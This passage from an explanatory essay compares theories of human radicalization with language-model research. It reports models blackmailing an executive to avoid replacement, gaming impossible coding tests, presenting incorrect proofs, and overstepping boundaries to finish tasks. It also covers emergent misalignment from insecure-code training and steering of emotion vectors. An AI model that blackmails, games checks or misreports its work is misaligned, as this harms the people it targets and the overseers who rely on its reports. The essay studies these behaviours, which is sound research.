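The comparison with violence is loose, since most of these measures were government policy. The effects were also tiny. For mandatory vaccination and quarantine, no single question about loss had a correlation above 0.1. Even so, the opposite directions of the effects are a problem for the idea that all losses increase the same need. If they do, the theory has to specify in advance when that need will lead people to accept an extreme measure and when it will lead them to resist one.

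### What would count as a need in a model

If people need to regain lost significance, that need should work much like hunger. Hunger grows while a person goes without food and fades after a meal. It can lead to cooking, begging or theft, and if one of these fails, the hungry person tries another. Similarly, insults should strengthen the need for significance, respect from any source should weaken it, and a person might try to satisfy it by taking up boxing, starting a business or joining a militia.

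In a language model, a need that changed during a conversation would have to arise from the context. A transcript containing five insults could play the role of a grudge if the model computed a signal from it that rose with each insult, fell when the user showed respect, and changed many kinds of behavior. The model could recompute this signal for every word it wrote. Evidence for such a need would have to show that a single signal responds to many kinds of slight and drives many kinds of remedy, since the model could instead have learned a separate response to each slight.

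### Rejected work and stated politics

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026) reports the most direct attempt to give language models a grievance. The researchers told each model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarize a technical document according to strict criteria. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently.

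The first factor was how readily the manager accepted the work. In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds, saying only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". The second factor was pay, which the model learned about after the task. Either all four workers received the same pay, or pay depended on performance, on a coin flip, or on a rule that favored a system operated by a human. The third was whether the manager was respectful or curt. The fourth was whether the model read that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced", as half the models did.

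Each model then rated, from 1 to 7, its agreement with political statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI systems. After the repeated rejections, all three models expressed less faith in the system, and the largest change was greater agreement that "Society needs radical restructuring". Only Sonnet also became more favorable to redistribution, unions and fair treatment of AI. When the researchers asked for tweets and opinion pieces, the words that most distinguished the rejected workers' writing were "unionize" and "hierarchy".

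The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, yet the researchers describe the largest standardized effect, Cohen's *d* of −0.6 for Sonnet, as medium to large. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers:

d = (m(rejected) − m(accepted)) / s

Here *s* is the standard deviation. A scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so a 5% shift is 0.3 points. If Sonnet's shift was that large, *s* was only 0.5. In the 2019 experiment by Bélanger and colleagues, recalling alienation changed people's support for violence by 0.26 points on a scale that spans five points, which is also about 5%. But the standard deviation was about 1.2, so *d* was only about 0.2. Running one model many times is like asking one person the same question many times, so the answers vary less than answers from many people. This is much of the reason the effect in Sonnet looks strong.

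Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* doesn't report a separate result for the threat of replacement, but it identifies the nature of the work as the main cause of the differences, which suggests that the threat also had little effect.

A curt manager shows disrespect, a coin flip that gives a colleague more money for the same work creates a typical grievance, and a warning about replacement threatens a loss. Significance quest theory should have predicted that all three would noticeably affect the models. If they had little effect, the obvious conclusion is that the models were not responding to lost significance.

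But repeated rejection is also a loss of significance, and perhaps a worse one. The worker does adequate work, is told it is inadequate, and can't find out why or object. Some of the models' writing fits this interpretation, such as a note by Gemini 3 Pro that advised a future worker to "remember the feeling of having no voice". The model was also rejected five or six times but told about its pay only once, so the null results may mean only that the other slights were too weak.

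The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because the two kinds of work differed in too many ways. The rejected workers did more work, wrote more text, repeated themselves, had longer conversations and received no explanation. Any of these differences could have shifted their answers. A better experiment would add a third group that went through the same number of revisions but was given a good reason for each. If this group's faith in the system fell as much, the cause would be the length or the repetition. If it didn't, arbitrary treatment would be a more likely cause.

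The researchers themselves favor a role-play explanation, suggesting that models given grinding work start to adopt the personas of people who do such work. They don't claim that the models' radicalization is equivalent to human radicalization. Their explanation is close to the context-continuation account. People who write about pointless revisions often go on to complain about bosses and the system, so a model trained on their writing would too.

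People also complain about rude managers and unfair pay, so a language model that continued such text should have become more critical in those conditions too. This makes the null results hard to explain with either role-play or significance quest theory. The rejections may have had more effect because they were part of the task and filled much of the context, while the other slights were incidental details. Researchers could test this by having the manager be rude in every message but accept the work the first time.

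The change, whatever its cause, was in the models' stated beliefs, which may not reflect underlying attitudes. None of the statements concerned violence, and support for unions is an ordinary political position. The researchers also found signs in some of the writing that models had detected they were in a study.

#### Notes to later instances

A model normally starts each conversation without any trace of the last, so it doesn't carry a grievance from one job to the next as a person can. To test whether a grievance could be passed on through notes, the researchers ran a follow-up of 320 sessions. They asked each model to write a short note for a future instance of itself working in a different setting. New instances then read the notes and did the easy version of the task. On average, those with notes from rejected workers still expressed more radical views than those with notes from accepted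 ones.

The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. They may be a counterpart of memory, since a story of mistreatment apparently changed political answers without containing any. The context-continuation account is also easy to apply, because a critical essay naturally follows a story of unheard complaints. An experimenter could edit the notes to find out which parts matter. If the effect persisted when the remarks about having no voice were removed and the practical advice was kept, the story of mistreatment could not be the cause.

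*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* calls the follow-up preliminary, though its practical lesson is less uncertain. Software that lets models learn by saving notes can also pass on an unintended slant, and the people who run the software may seldom read those notes.

### Desperation as a candidate motive

The overwork experiment measured only what the models wrote. A motive should also be detectable as a state that comes before the behavior and changes it. The best candidate for such a state so far comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the overwork experiment.

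The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "desperate", "calm" and "proud", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and derived a direction for each emotion, called an emotion vector, by subtracting the average activations across all emotions from the average for that emotion. This method is similar to the one behind the Assistant Axis. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

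The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation and not only to emotional words. When a user's message mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level, though the rest of the message stayed the same. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303.

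In a companion article of the same title, Anthropic describes how the "desperate" vector's activation changed while the model worked on a programming task to sum a list of numbers within a time limit it could not meet honestly. The activation was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, then subsided once the shortcut passed.

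This is roughly how hunger behaves. The same "desperate" vector also influenced blackmail. In a test scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this rate to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to zero. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

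*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar effect in another company's model.

In this case study, Gemma 3 12B, facing a shutdown, blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. Steering the model along a direction from "calm" to "desperate" raised or lowered the rate. Standard steering methods did not work with a more obvious direction, which distinguished the runs that ended in blackmail from the others. A signal that predicts what a model will do may therefore be useless for changing it, even when a nearby emotional signal works.

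Desperation thus resembles a need in that it rises with failure, falls with apparent success and promotes at least two different ways out of trouble. But it isn't a need for significance. A model running out of time on a sum has lost options rather than respect. *This Tiny Open-Source AI Started Gaming Tests When Put Under Pressure* offers a small hint that the difference matters. It tested Qwen 3.5 0.8B on impossible coding tasks, with follow-up messages in eight emotional tones, including shame and threat. Plain pressure produced the most signs of shortcuts, in 11 of 20 runs. The runs were too few and the model too small to show that shame is ineffective, but the result doesn't support the idea that humiliation is especially effective.

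#### Whether the vectors are motives

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude's vectors are functional emotions. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they prepare to flee, and these changes last for the whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors only change what the model writes, as any other feature of the context would. This objection matters for significance quest theory, according to which a dominant need suppresses competing needs rather than adding one more influence.

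A model's attention could narrow even though the structure of its computation is fixed, because the weight it gives to each part of its context depends on its activations. Their claim that the fixed structure rules out narrowing therefore goes further than the evidence. Strengthening "desperate", for example, could make the model neglect its instructions or other people's interests. Researchers could measure whether desperation reduces the influence of unrelated goals. Such a reduction would be the closest thing yet to a dominant need.

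Their point about duration is stronger. A grudge persists in the person who holds it, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting neural activity that stored the assistant's emotional state. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so they follow a fictional character while the model writes a story and may return to the assistant afterwards. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active first for the executive, who begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and only later for the assistant.

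The model can still recover an earlier emotion by attending to earlier text. The later layers showed a weaker happy response to the same sentence about an anniversary party when the user had said the marriage was going badly than when the user had said it was going well. The context therefore plays some of the role that memory plays in people, but deleting a sentence from it could remove the emotion completely, which therapy cannot do.

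Researchers also dispute what the vectors represent. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that they track situations, such as having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from emotional stories would pick them up. On this view, the "desperate" vector weakens after a shortcut works because the model is no longer stuck, and this explanation doesn't require any feeling to have been relieved.

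Peiris draws on an episode in Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then replaced it as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors are emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But a student who wrongly believes he has solved a problem also feels satisfied. Apparent success can satisfy a need, so this episode doesn't favor either view.

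In the same model, however, strengthening positive emotions increased destructive actions, such as overstepping a boundary to finish a task, and strengthening negative emotions reduced them. This is harder to explain by distress alone. Steering toward a perfectionist character, a trait rather than an emotion, also reduced destructive actions. Peiris argues that all of these change whether the model represents its situation as calling for decisive action or for care. If so, monitoring only for desperation would miss some dangerous behavior.

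The labels matter less to the comparison with human motives than they might seem to. A representation of "few options left" could function as a need if it rose and fell in the right circumstances and led the model to look for remedies. The blackmail experiment gives some reason to think that this state affects the model's conduct beyond the effect of the text, because steering changed that conduct while the emails stayed the same. Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors during episodes when the model concealed its actions. If the vectors stayed flat while other features associated with concealment were active, they would clearly be missing something important.

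*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the evidence that the vectors represent emotion concepts. The study repeated the story-writing procedure with twelve emotions, but replaced the language model's activations with an average of fixed word vectors for each story. These averages identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion, even though the writer of the stories was told not to name the emotion. Much of what looks like a grasp of emotion may therefore be vocabulary. The result does not affect the steering experiments, which tested whether the vectors change a model's behavior, such as its use of blackmail.

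Anthropic also reports that using steering to strengthen the "desperate" vector increased cheating even in some cases where the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, a reader of the transcript would have seen no warning. But the researchers had added the desperation artificially, so it had no source in the text. A harder test is whether the vector, without steering, predicts cheating better than a second model that reads the same transcript.

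### Restoring significance

If lost significance causes radicalization, restoring it should reverse some of the effect. The closest human evidence comes from Sri Lanka, where *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova et al., 2018) studied former Tamil Tigers in a rehabilitation program that offered training and other ways to regain a sense of worth. Over a year, extremism declined more among detainees in the full program than among those in a minimal version. However, the study was not a randomized trial, and detainees who hope for release have a reason to sound moderate.

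None of the studies of language models described here includes the corresponding experiment, which would be easy to run. After the fifth rejection, the manager could admit that the summary had been good and credit Worker C in front of the team. In a second version, the manager would accept the summary without comment, and in a third, the conversation would move to an unrelated task of the same length. The third version is an essential control because a few ordinary requests can bring a drifting model back toward its default persona without anyone showing it respect.

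If an apology reduced the models' criticism of the system, that would be weak evidence of a need for significance, since wronged workers in stories also calm down when someone apologizes. If the models do have such a need, praise for an earlier, unrelated piece of work should also reduce their criticism, even while the unfair rejection stands. A second model could forecast the survey answers from each transcript, to show how much of the recovery a reader would expect anyway.

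The researchers would also need to look inside the model. They could derive a vector for humiliation in the same way as the one for desperation, and check whether it rises with each rejection and falls after either kind of praise. They could then weaken it in the rejected workers without changing the conversation, and strengthen it in workers whose summaries the manager had accepted. Significance quest theory predicts that faith in the system would recover in the rejected workers and fall in the accepted ones. If it changed in neither group, the rejections must have affected the answers in some other way.

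## Narratives that justify extreme acts

A humiliated person may not know whom to blame and may be reluctant to hurt anyone. In the 3N model, an extremist narrative removes both obstacles by providing a grievance and a culprit and presenting violence against the culprit as permitted or even required.

One such narrative is the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that describes mass immigration as a deliberate plan to replace white Westerners. *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25* (den Elzen, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that belief in this theory predicts support for the violent persecution of Muslims. It also describes an experiment in which people who imagined living in a society full of conspiracies expressed stronger violent intentions than people who imagined one with few. But most people who believe conspiracy theories don't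 seem to turn to violence, so the narrative can't be enough on its own to make someone violent.

*Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) uses the plagues of Egypt to illustrate how a story can turn a grievance into permission for extreme acts. Pharaoh refuses to free the Hebrews and ignores Moses' warning, so God sends famine and disease. Within the story, the suffering of ordinary Egyptians, who had no say in Pharaoh's decision, looks like a necessary means to a just end. Stories may be especially persuasive because people absorbed in a story raise fewer objections to it.

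### How a justification removes restraint

Albert Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) explains how people with ordinary moral standards can do terrible things. People compare their conduct with the standards they have learned. They feel guilt and remorse when they recognize that they are doing wrong, and expecting these feelings normally holds them back. But this restraint has to be activated, and a person who doesn't see an act as wrong, or as his own, expects no guilt and has less reason to stop.

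*Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) groups the ways of switching off this restraint by what the person reinterprets. Applied to a bomber, they might look like this:

| What he reinterprets | Mechanism | What he might tell himself |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | "We are defending our children" |
| The act | Euphemism | "It is an operation" |
| The act | Comparison | "They have killed far more" |
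| His responsibility | Displacement | "My commander ordered it" |
| His responsibility | Diffusion | "I only drove the car" |
| The harm | Minimizing | "The building was probably empty" |
| The victims | Dehumanization | "They are vermin" |
| The victims | Blame | "They brought it on themselves" |

A bomber may still believe that murder is wrong. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) write in *Mechanisms of moral disengagement in the exercise of moral agency* that selective disengagement lets people behave differently "with the same moral standards". He could therefore be honest with his neighbors and gentle with his children while he plans the attack.

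Justifying violence to oneself was also the strongest factor in the international tournament by Bélanger and colleagues. *'It's not just immoral!'* cites research that links moral disengagement to delinquent acts and to less willingness to seek justice when members of one's own group commit political violence. These are associations, so the justification may come after the act. A better test would weaken the justification and see whether violence becomes less likely.

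### Attempts to counter the narrative

Programs that spread counter-narratives attempt something like this. Carthy and colleagues found 19 studies that compared a counter-narrative with a control or measured people before and after it. In 11 randomized trials, the counter-narratives reduced risk factors for violent radicalization by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, a small effect. In seven studies without randomization, the average reduction was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

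The risk factors were mostly attitudes toward another group. In the randomized trials, participants became less hostile and saw the other group as less of a physical danger. Symbolic threat, the sense that the other group endangers one's values or interests, did not change reliably. In one trial this measure rose sharply after participants watched Muslim characters helping their neighbors. One question in the measure was whether most people would think less of a Muslim, so the viewers may have become more aware of other people's prejudice without becoming more prejudiced themselves.

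There is much less evidence about violence itself. Carthy and colleagues counted three studies with outcomes close to violent intent and called the results inconclusive. One measured Americans' support for military action in Muslim countries and the other two measured agreement with extremist propaganda, neither of which shows whether a participant would attack anyone.

The programs also tended to challenge beliefs about who was to blame, rather than the belief that violence was justified. Nearly half used examples that contradicted a stereotype, such as Muslims volunteering at Christmas. A person may come to like Muslims more without changing their mind about when violence is justified. The review therefore provides some evidence that stories affect hostility, but it can't establish that removing a moral justification for violence restores restraint.

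### Persuasion and reading in a model's context

It is much easier to give a language model a new argument and measure what changes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its position, had it complete a task that added text to its context, and then asked again.

Some tasks involved deliberate persuasion, with two models discussing a moral dilemma or a safety query for up to ten rounds. The safety queries were requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. In debates, each model could defend its side using any approach. In one-sided persuasion, one model used a set technique, such as offering facts, appealing to values or encouraging empathy.

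In other tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or searched the web for material and took notes, with nobody trying to persuade it. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. The researchers then asked the model about issues such as gun control and abortion.

They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behavior by giving it a practical task with several software tools, where each choice implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed, with stated belief before the slash and behavior after it. The persuasion column covers fact-based arguments.

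| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
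| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Deliberate persuasion produced larger changes than reading in every model tested on both. Part of this gap may be due to the questions, since the persuasion tasks concerned ethics and safety while the reading tasks concerned politics. Web research had the least effect on stated beliefs, probably because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries, whereas the reading task supplied whole texts.

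GPT-5's 72.7% figure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show how often the model became less cautious. Claude often refused the safety queries and then tended to convince its partner that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably toward greater caution.

There is little sign here that moral arguments remove a restraint that other arguments leave in place. If they did, appeals to values should have worked better than facts, but they changed 60.8% of GPT-5's stated positions, the lowest share of any technique. They did move its ratings on a 100-point scale the furthest. The choice of technique made no significant difference to behavior.

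In the persuasion task, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. After a debate, Claude changed 40.0% of its tool choices but only 24.9% of its stated positions. This looks a little like moral disengagement, in which people change their conduct but not their standards. But GPT-5 showed a larger change in stated positions than in tool choices. The two measures also used different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. And a model risks nothing by choosing a different tool, while a person who moves from opinion to violence risks prison or death.

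#### What the reading changed

Models that read a political text usually shifted toward its politics. Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the text mattered by replacing the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question with a redaction notice. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its positions after reading conservative texts with as many as 200 sentences redacted. They conclude that a text's broader framing drives the change more than specific information does.

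The reverse test complicates this conclusion, because Grok changed 77% to 90% of its positions after reading only the most relevant sentences from the conservative texts. The relevant sentences and the rest of the text therefore each seem to have been enough to change Grok's positions. This test covered only ten questions and three conservative texts, and DeepSeek changed far fewer positions in either condition.

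The context-continuation account fits both results. After 80,000 words of conservative prose, a conservative answer is a likely continuation, whether or not the text mentions the topic of the question. A person who reads such a book can still give their own answer. To test whether a model does something similar, researchers could prompt it separately for the author's likely answer and for its own.

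### Retraining with a stated purpose

Geng and colleagues changed only the context. Retraining, which changes the parameters *θ*, is a different process from persona drift, but it is relevant here because some retraining experiments kept a harmful act the same and varied only the reason for it.

Jan Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

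Betley and others also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for the security holes and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching students to recognize them. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The proposed explanation was that an assistant with good intentions might also write flawed code for a teacher, so the examples no longer suggested malice.

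Bayes' rule makes this idea more precise. Suppose training works roughly like an inference about which character would have written the examples:

O(after) = O(before) × P(act | malicious, request) / P(act | honest, request)

Here *O* is the odds that the character is malicious. If a malicious assistant puts a security hole in half of its ordinary programs and an honest one does so by mistake in 5%, each flawed program multiplies the odds by 10. If a teacher requests the hole, both assistants supply it and the odds stay the same. This calculation shows how a stated purpose can change what an act implies about the actor, though training doesn't literally perform it.

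#### Making the bad behavior expected

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this effect into a training technique. They added an instruction calling for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed it when they tested the model. For example, they trained a model on capitalized Spanish answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

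With insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broader misconduct, though the models still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The mathematics of training supports this. For each word in an example, training pushes up the network's score for that word in proportion to

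1 − p

where *p* is the probability the network already gives the word. If an insecure line has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.8, the push falls to 0.2.

Other tests support the same explanation. An instruction about writing code had a protective effect when it mentioned subtle errors, but not when it left out any mention of errors. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked much like a direct instruction to speak Spanish, though a similar test with a character who used capitals was less successful. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that elicited more bad behavior before training left less of it afterward.

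Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others reported that models that learned to hack also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude. The proposed explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad characters, and that permission breaks the association.

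#### The 2026 retest

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment and found that the protection was incomplete. GPT-4.1 models trained on code requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers placed the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In one example, a model asked about gender roles replied that women "belong in the kitchen". Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, with only 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

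The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The misconduct is still broad, but it appears only when the prompt resembles the training examples. Inoculation prompting had a similar result in a test on GPT-4.1 models trained on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Most inoculated models almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculating instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

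Some of the protection may have little to do with justification. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Nothing in these examples excused the poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Fish had become a cue for the bad behavior, as the class had in the teaching experiment.

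Who wrote the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Anthropic's models also learned from their own answers, which may partly explain their better results.

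A written chain of reasoning may also help, since it can include an explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. In DeepSeek V3.1, misalignment under the original instruction was 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning and 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed. An earlier version of the experiment, which used answers from a model that didn't reason, produced 18.4%. The explanation can account only for the difference between 6.3% and 3.1%, because the answers in the earlier version also differed in other ways.

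### Two effects of a justification

In both people and models, harm is more likely where a justification for it applies. A militant who has justified one attack should find the next one easier, because he still believes the justification when he plans it. A model that learned a harmful act together with a justification usually does less harm afterwards in standard tests, which remove the justification. When researchers restore it, as in the Hitler experiment, the bad behavior often returns.

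Under Bandura's theory, people who do harm in one setting can also behave well in others, because they disengage their standards selectively. A soldier who kills in war can be gentle at home, and a model that misbehaves when a prompt mentions a class can be harmless in other conversations. The patterns of behavior are similar, but the causes seem to differ.

In Bandura's account, a justification prevents guilt by making a harmful act look acceptable. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" does not make harm look acceptable. A person who accepted that description would presumably feel more guilt, or would have given up on being good, yet the instruction protected the models from emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same instruction reduced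 the misalignment in that case, although there was no harm to excuse.

The meaning of a justification should also matter more than its wording. A person who feels free to lie because his commander ordered it should feel less free when the commander forbids it. But in the Hitler experiment, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the original instruction did too. The models had apparently learned to respond partly to the wording.

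Moral disengagement therefore has no demonstrated mechanistic counterpart in these models. Nobody has identified a state in them that functions like guilt, and changing the justification doesn't have the effects that Bandura's theory predicts. The training results are compatible with a broad version of the context-continuation account, in which training changes which continuations are likely and the prompt selects among them.

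An experiment within one conversation would be a fairer comparison because the model's weights, *θ*, would stay the same. Researchers could give a model a transcript in which it wrote insecure code, either at a teacher's request or secretly, and then ask for help with an unrelated harmful act. The model should help more often after writing the code secretly if it treats its past acts as evidence of its character, and more often after the teacher's request if a justification weakens a general restraint. Researchers would also need a transcript with secure code to tell whether either history increased harm at all.

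The way people judge themselves is a closer human parallel to the training results. A locksmith who opens a door for a locked-out owner doesn't conclude that he is a burglar, though someone who picks the same lock at night might. The locksmith's reason changes what the act implies about him, much as the teacher's request changes what insecure code implies about the assistant. The parallel is incomplete, though. Another call from a locked-out owner wouldn't turn the locksmith into a burglar, but another mention of a class made some of the GPT-4.1 models express contempt for women.

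## Like-minded company and mutual reinforcement

People usually hear a justification for violence from others rather than working it out by themselves, and they hear it again each time they meet. In the 3N model, these others are the network.

Groups can also make their members more extreme even when nobody in them is recruiting or has any interest in violence. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up further in that direction than they began. Psychologists call this group polarization.

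### How groups make their members more extreme

In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked secondary-school students in Paris to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to 3. The students first answered alone, then discussed the statements in groups of four until they agreed on a rating. Their individual ratings were mildly favorable to de Gaulle, averaging about 0.9, and mildly critical of Americans, averaging about −0.6. The groups settled on more extreme ratings, averaging about 1.2 for de Gaulle and about −1.0 for Americans.

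One explanation is that people learn new arguments from discussion. Suppose a student knows three arguments for de Gaulle and two against. Her companions also like him, but for partly different reasons, so she hears four new arguments in his favor and only one against. She now knows seven for and three against, and has some reason to like him more. On this account, a group whose members all know the same arguments shouldn't polarize.

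Another explanation is that people compare themselves with others, and many like to think they hold their group's values a little more firmly than the average member. If a student finds that her companions admire de Gaulle more than she expected, she has to admire him more to stay above the average. On this account, opinions should shift even when people learn each other's ratings without hearing any arguments. Experimenters have found evidence for both explanations. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found a stronger average effect for arguments (a correlation of about 0.75) than for comparison (about 0.44).

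Radical groups add pressures that a classroom lacks. Members may praise a friend who says something extreme and mock one who hesitates. If the doubters then leave, the group becomes more extreme on average even if nobody changes their mind, and it also loses the doubters' arguments. Even one dissenter can weaken the pressure to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when one actor gave the right answer. A group that separates its members from family and old friends removes the people most likely to dissent.

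The students in Paris shifted their attitudes by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, which doesn't show that they would act differently. Polarization could therefore plausibly push people toward extreme beliefs, but it explains much less about extreme acts.

Group polarization also differs from following a leader. If one member of a group starts at the extreme and the others move toward him, persuasion or conformity explains the change. In Moscovici and Zavalloni's groups, the average position became more extreme without anyone holding a fixed extreme position. Most experiments on language models have included a participant with a fixed extreme position, so they bear more on persuasion than on polarization.

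### One model pressing another

Seckin and colleagues had one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the influencer, press a belief on another copy playing a survey-based persona. In the resonance condition, the influencer strengthened a belief that mattered to the persona, such as that satisfying work makes a big difference to well-being. In the persuasion condition, it promoted a belief that the persona had picked from a list of ten as resonating with it least, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee. Each condition had a matched neutral control.

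The questionnaire covered six measures:

| Measure | What the persona reported |
|---|---|
| Importance | How much the belief mattered to it, on five levels |
| Affective polarization | How much warmer it felt toward supporters than opponents, each rated from 0 to 100 |
| Money | What it would pay each month to support the belief |
| Time | Hours per week it would spend on the belief |
| Violent protest | Whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, on five levels |
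| War | Whether it would go to war to defend the belief, on five levels |

Persuasion raised all six measures above the control, though the effect on violent protest was small. Support for violent protest fell at first in both groups, and the personas under pressure scored higher only after about ten turns. Resonance had larger effects on every measure. To compare the two, Seckin and colleagues subtracted each control from its own treatment and then took the difference:

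Δ = (R(pressed) − R(control)) − (P(pressed) − P(control))

Here *R* is the score under resonance and *P* the score under persuasion. Δ was positive from the start of the conversation and grew as it went on. Seckin and colleagues attribute the early gap to the personas already caring more about the important belief. But that existing concern is present in both *R*(pressed) and *R*(control), so the subtraction should remove it. The early gap more likely reflects a fast response to the influencer's first messages.

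The larger effect of resonance fits the human finding that people are easier to move further in a direction they already favor. But the choice of topics could also explain it. The important beliefs concerned work, family, money and health, while the unimportant ones concerned things like roses, showers and winter. People rarely take extreme positions on topics like roses, in life or in fiction, so a model that merely continued the conversation would plausibly have shown the same difference. A cleaner test would press the same belief on personas that care about satisfying work and personas that don't.

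The controls have a similar problem. The influencer's instructions gave it a fixed position on the same scales as the questionnaire. In the pressure condition, it would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, and it rated supporters at 100 and opponents at 0. In the controls, it would spend no time or money and rated both groups at 50. If it mentioned any of these numbers in conversation, the persona could have repeated or roughly matched them. A person might do the same, but copying a number is weak evidence of a more extreme conviction. Researchers could check whether the effect persists in conversations where the influencer never gives a figure.

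Seckin and colleagues also varied the tactics the influencer used to reinforce important beliefs. Some relied on emotion, some on approval and some on claims. All worked better than the control, but none was the most effective on every measure. Most scores rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, which fits poorly with accounts of radicalization as a long, gradual process.

#### How firm the results are

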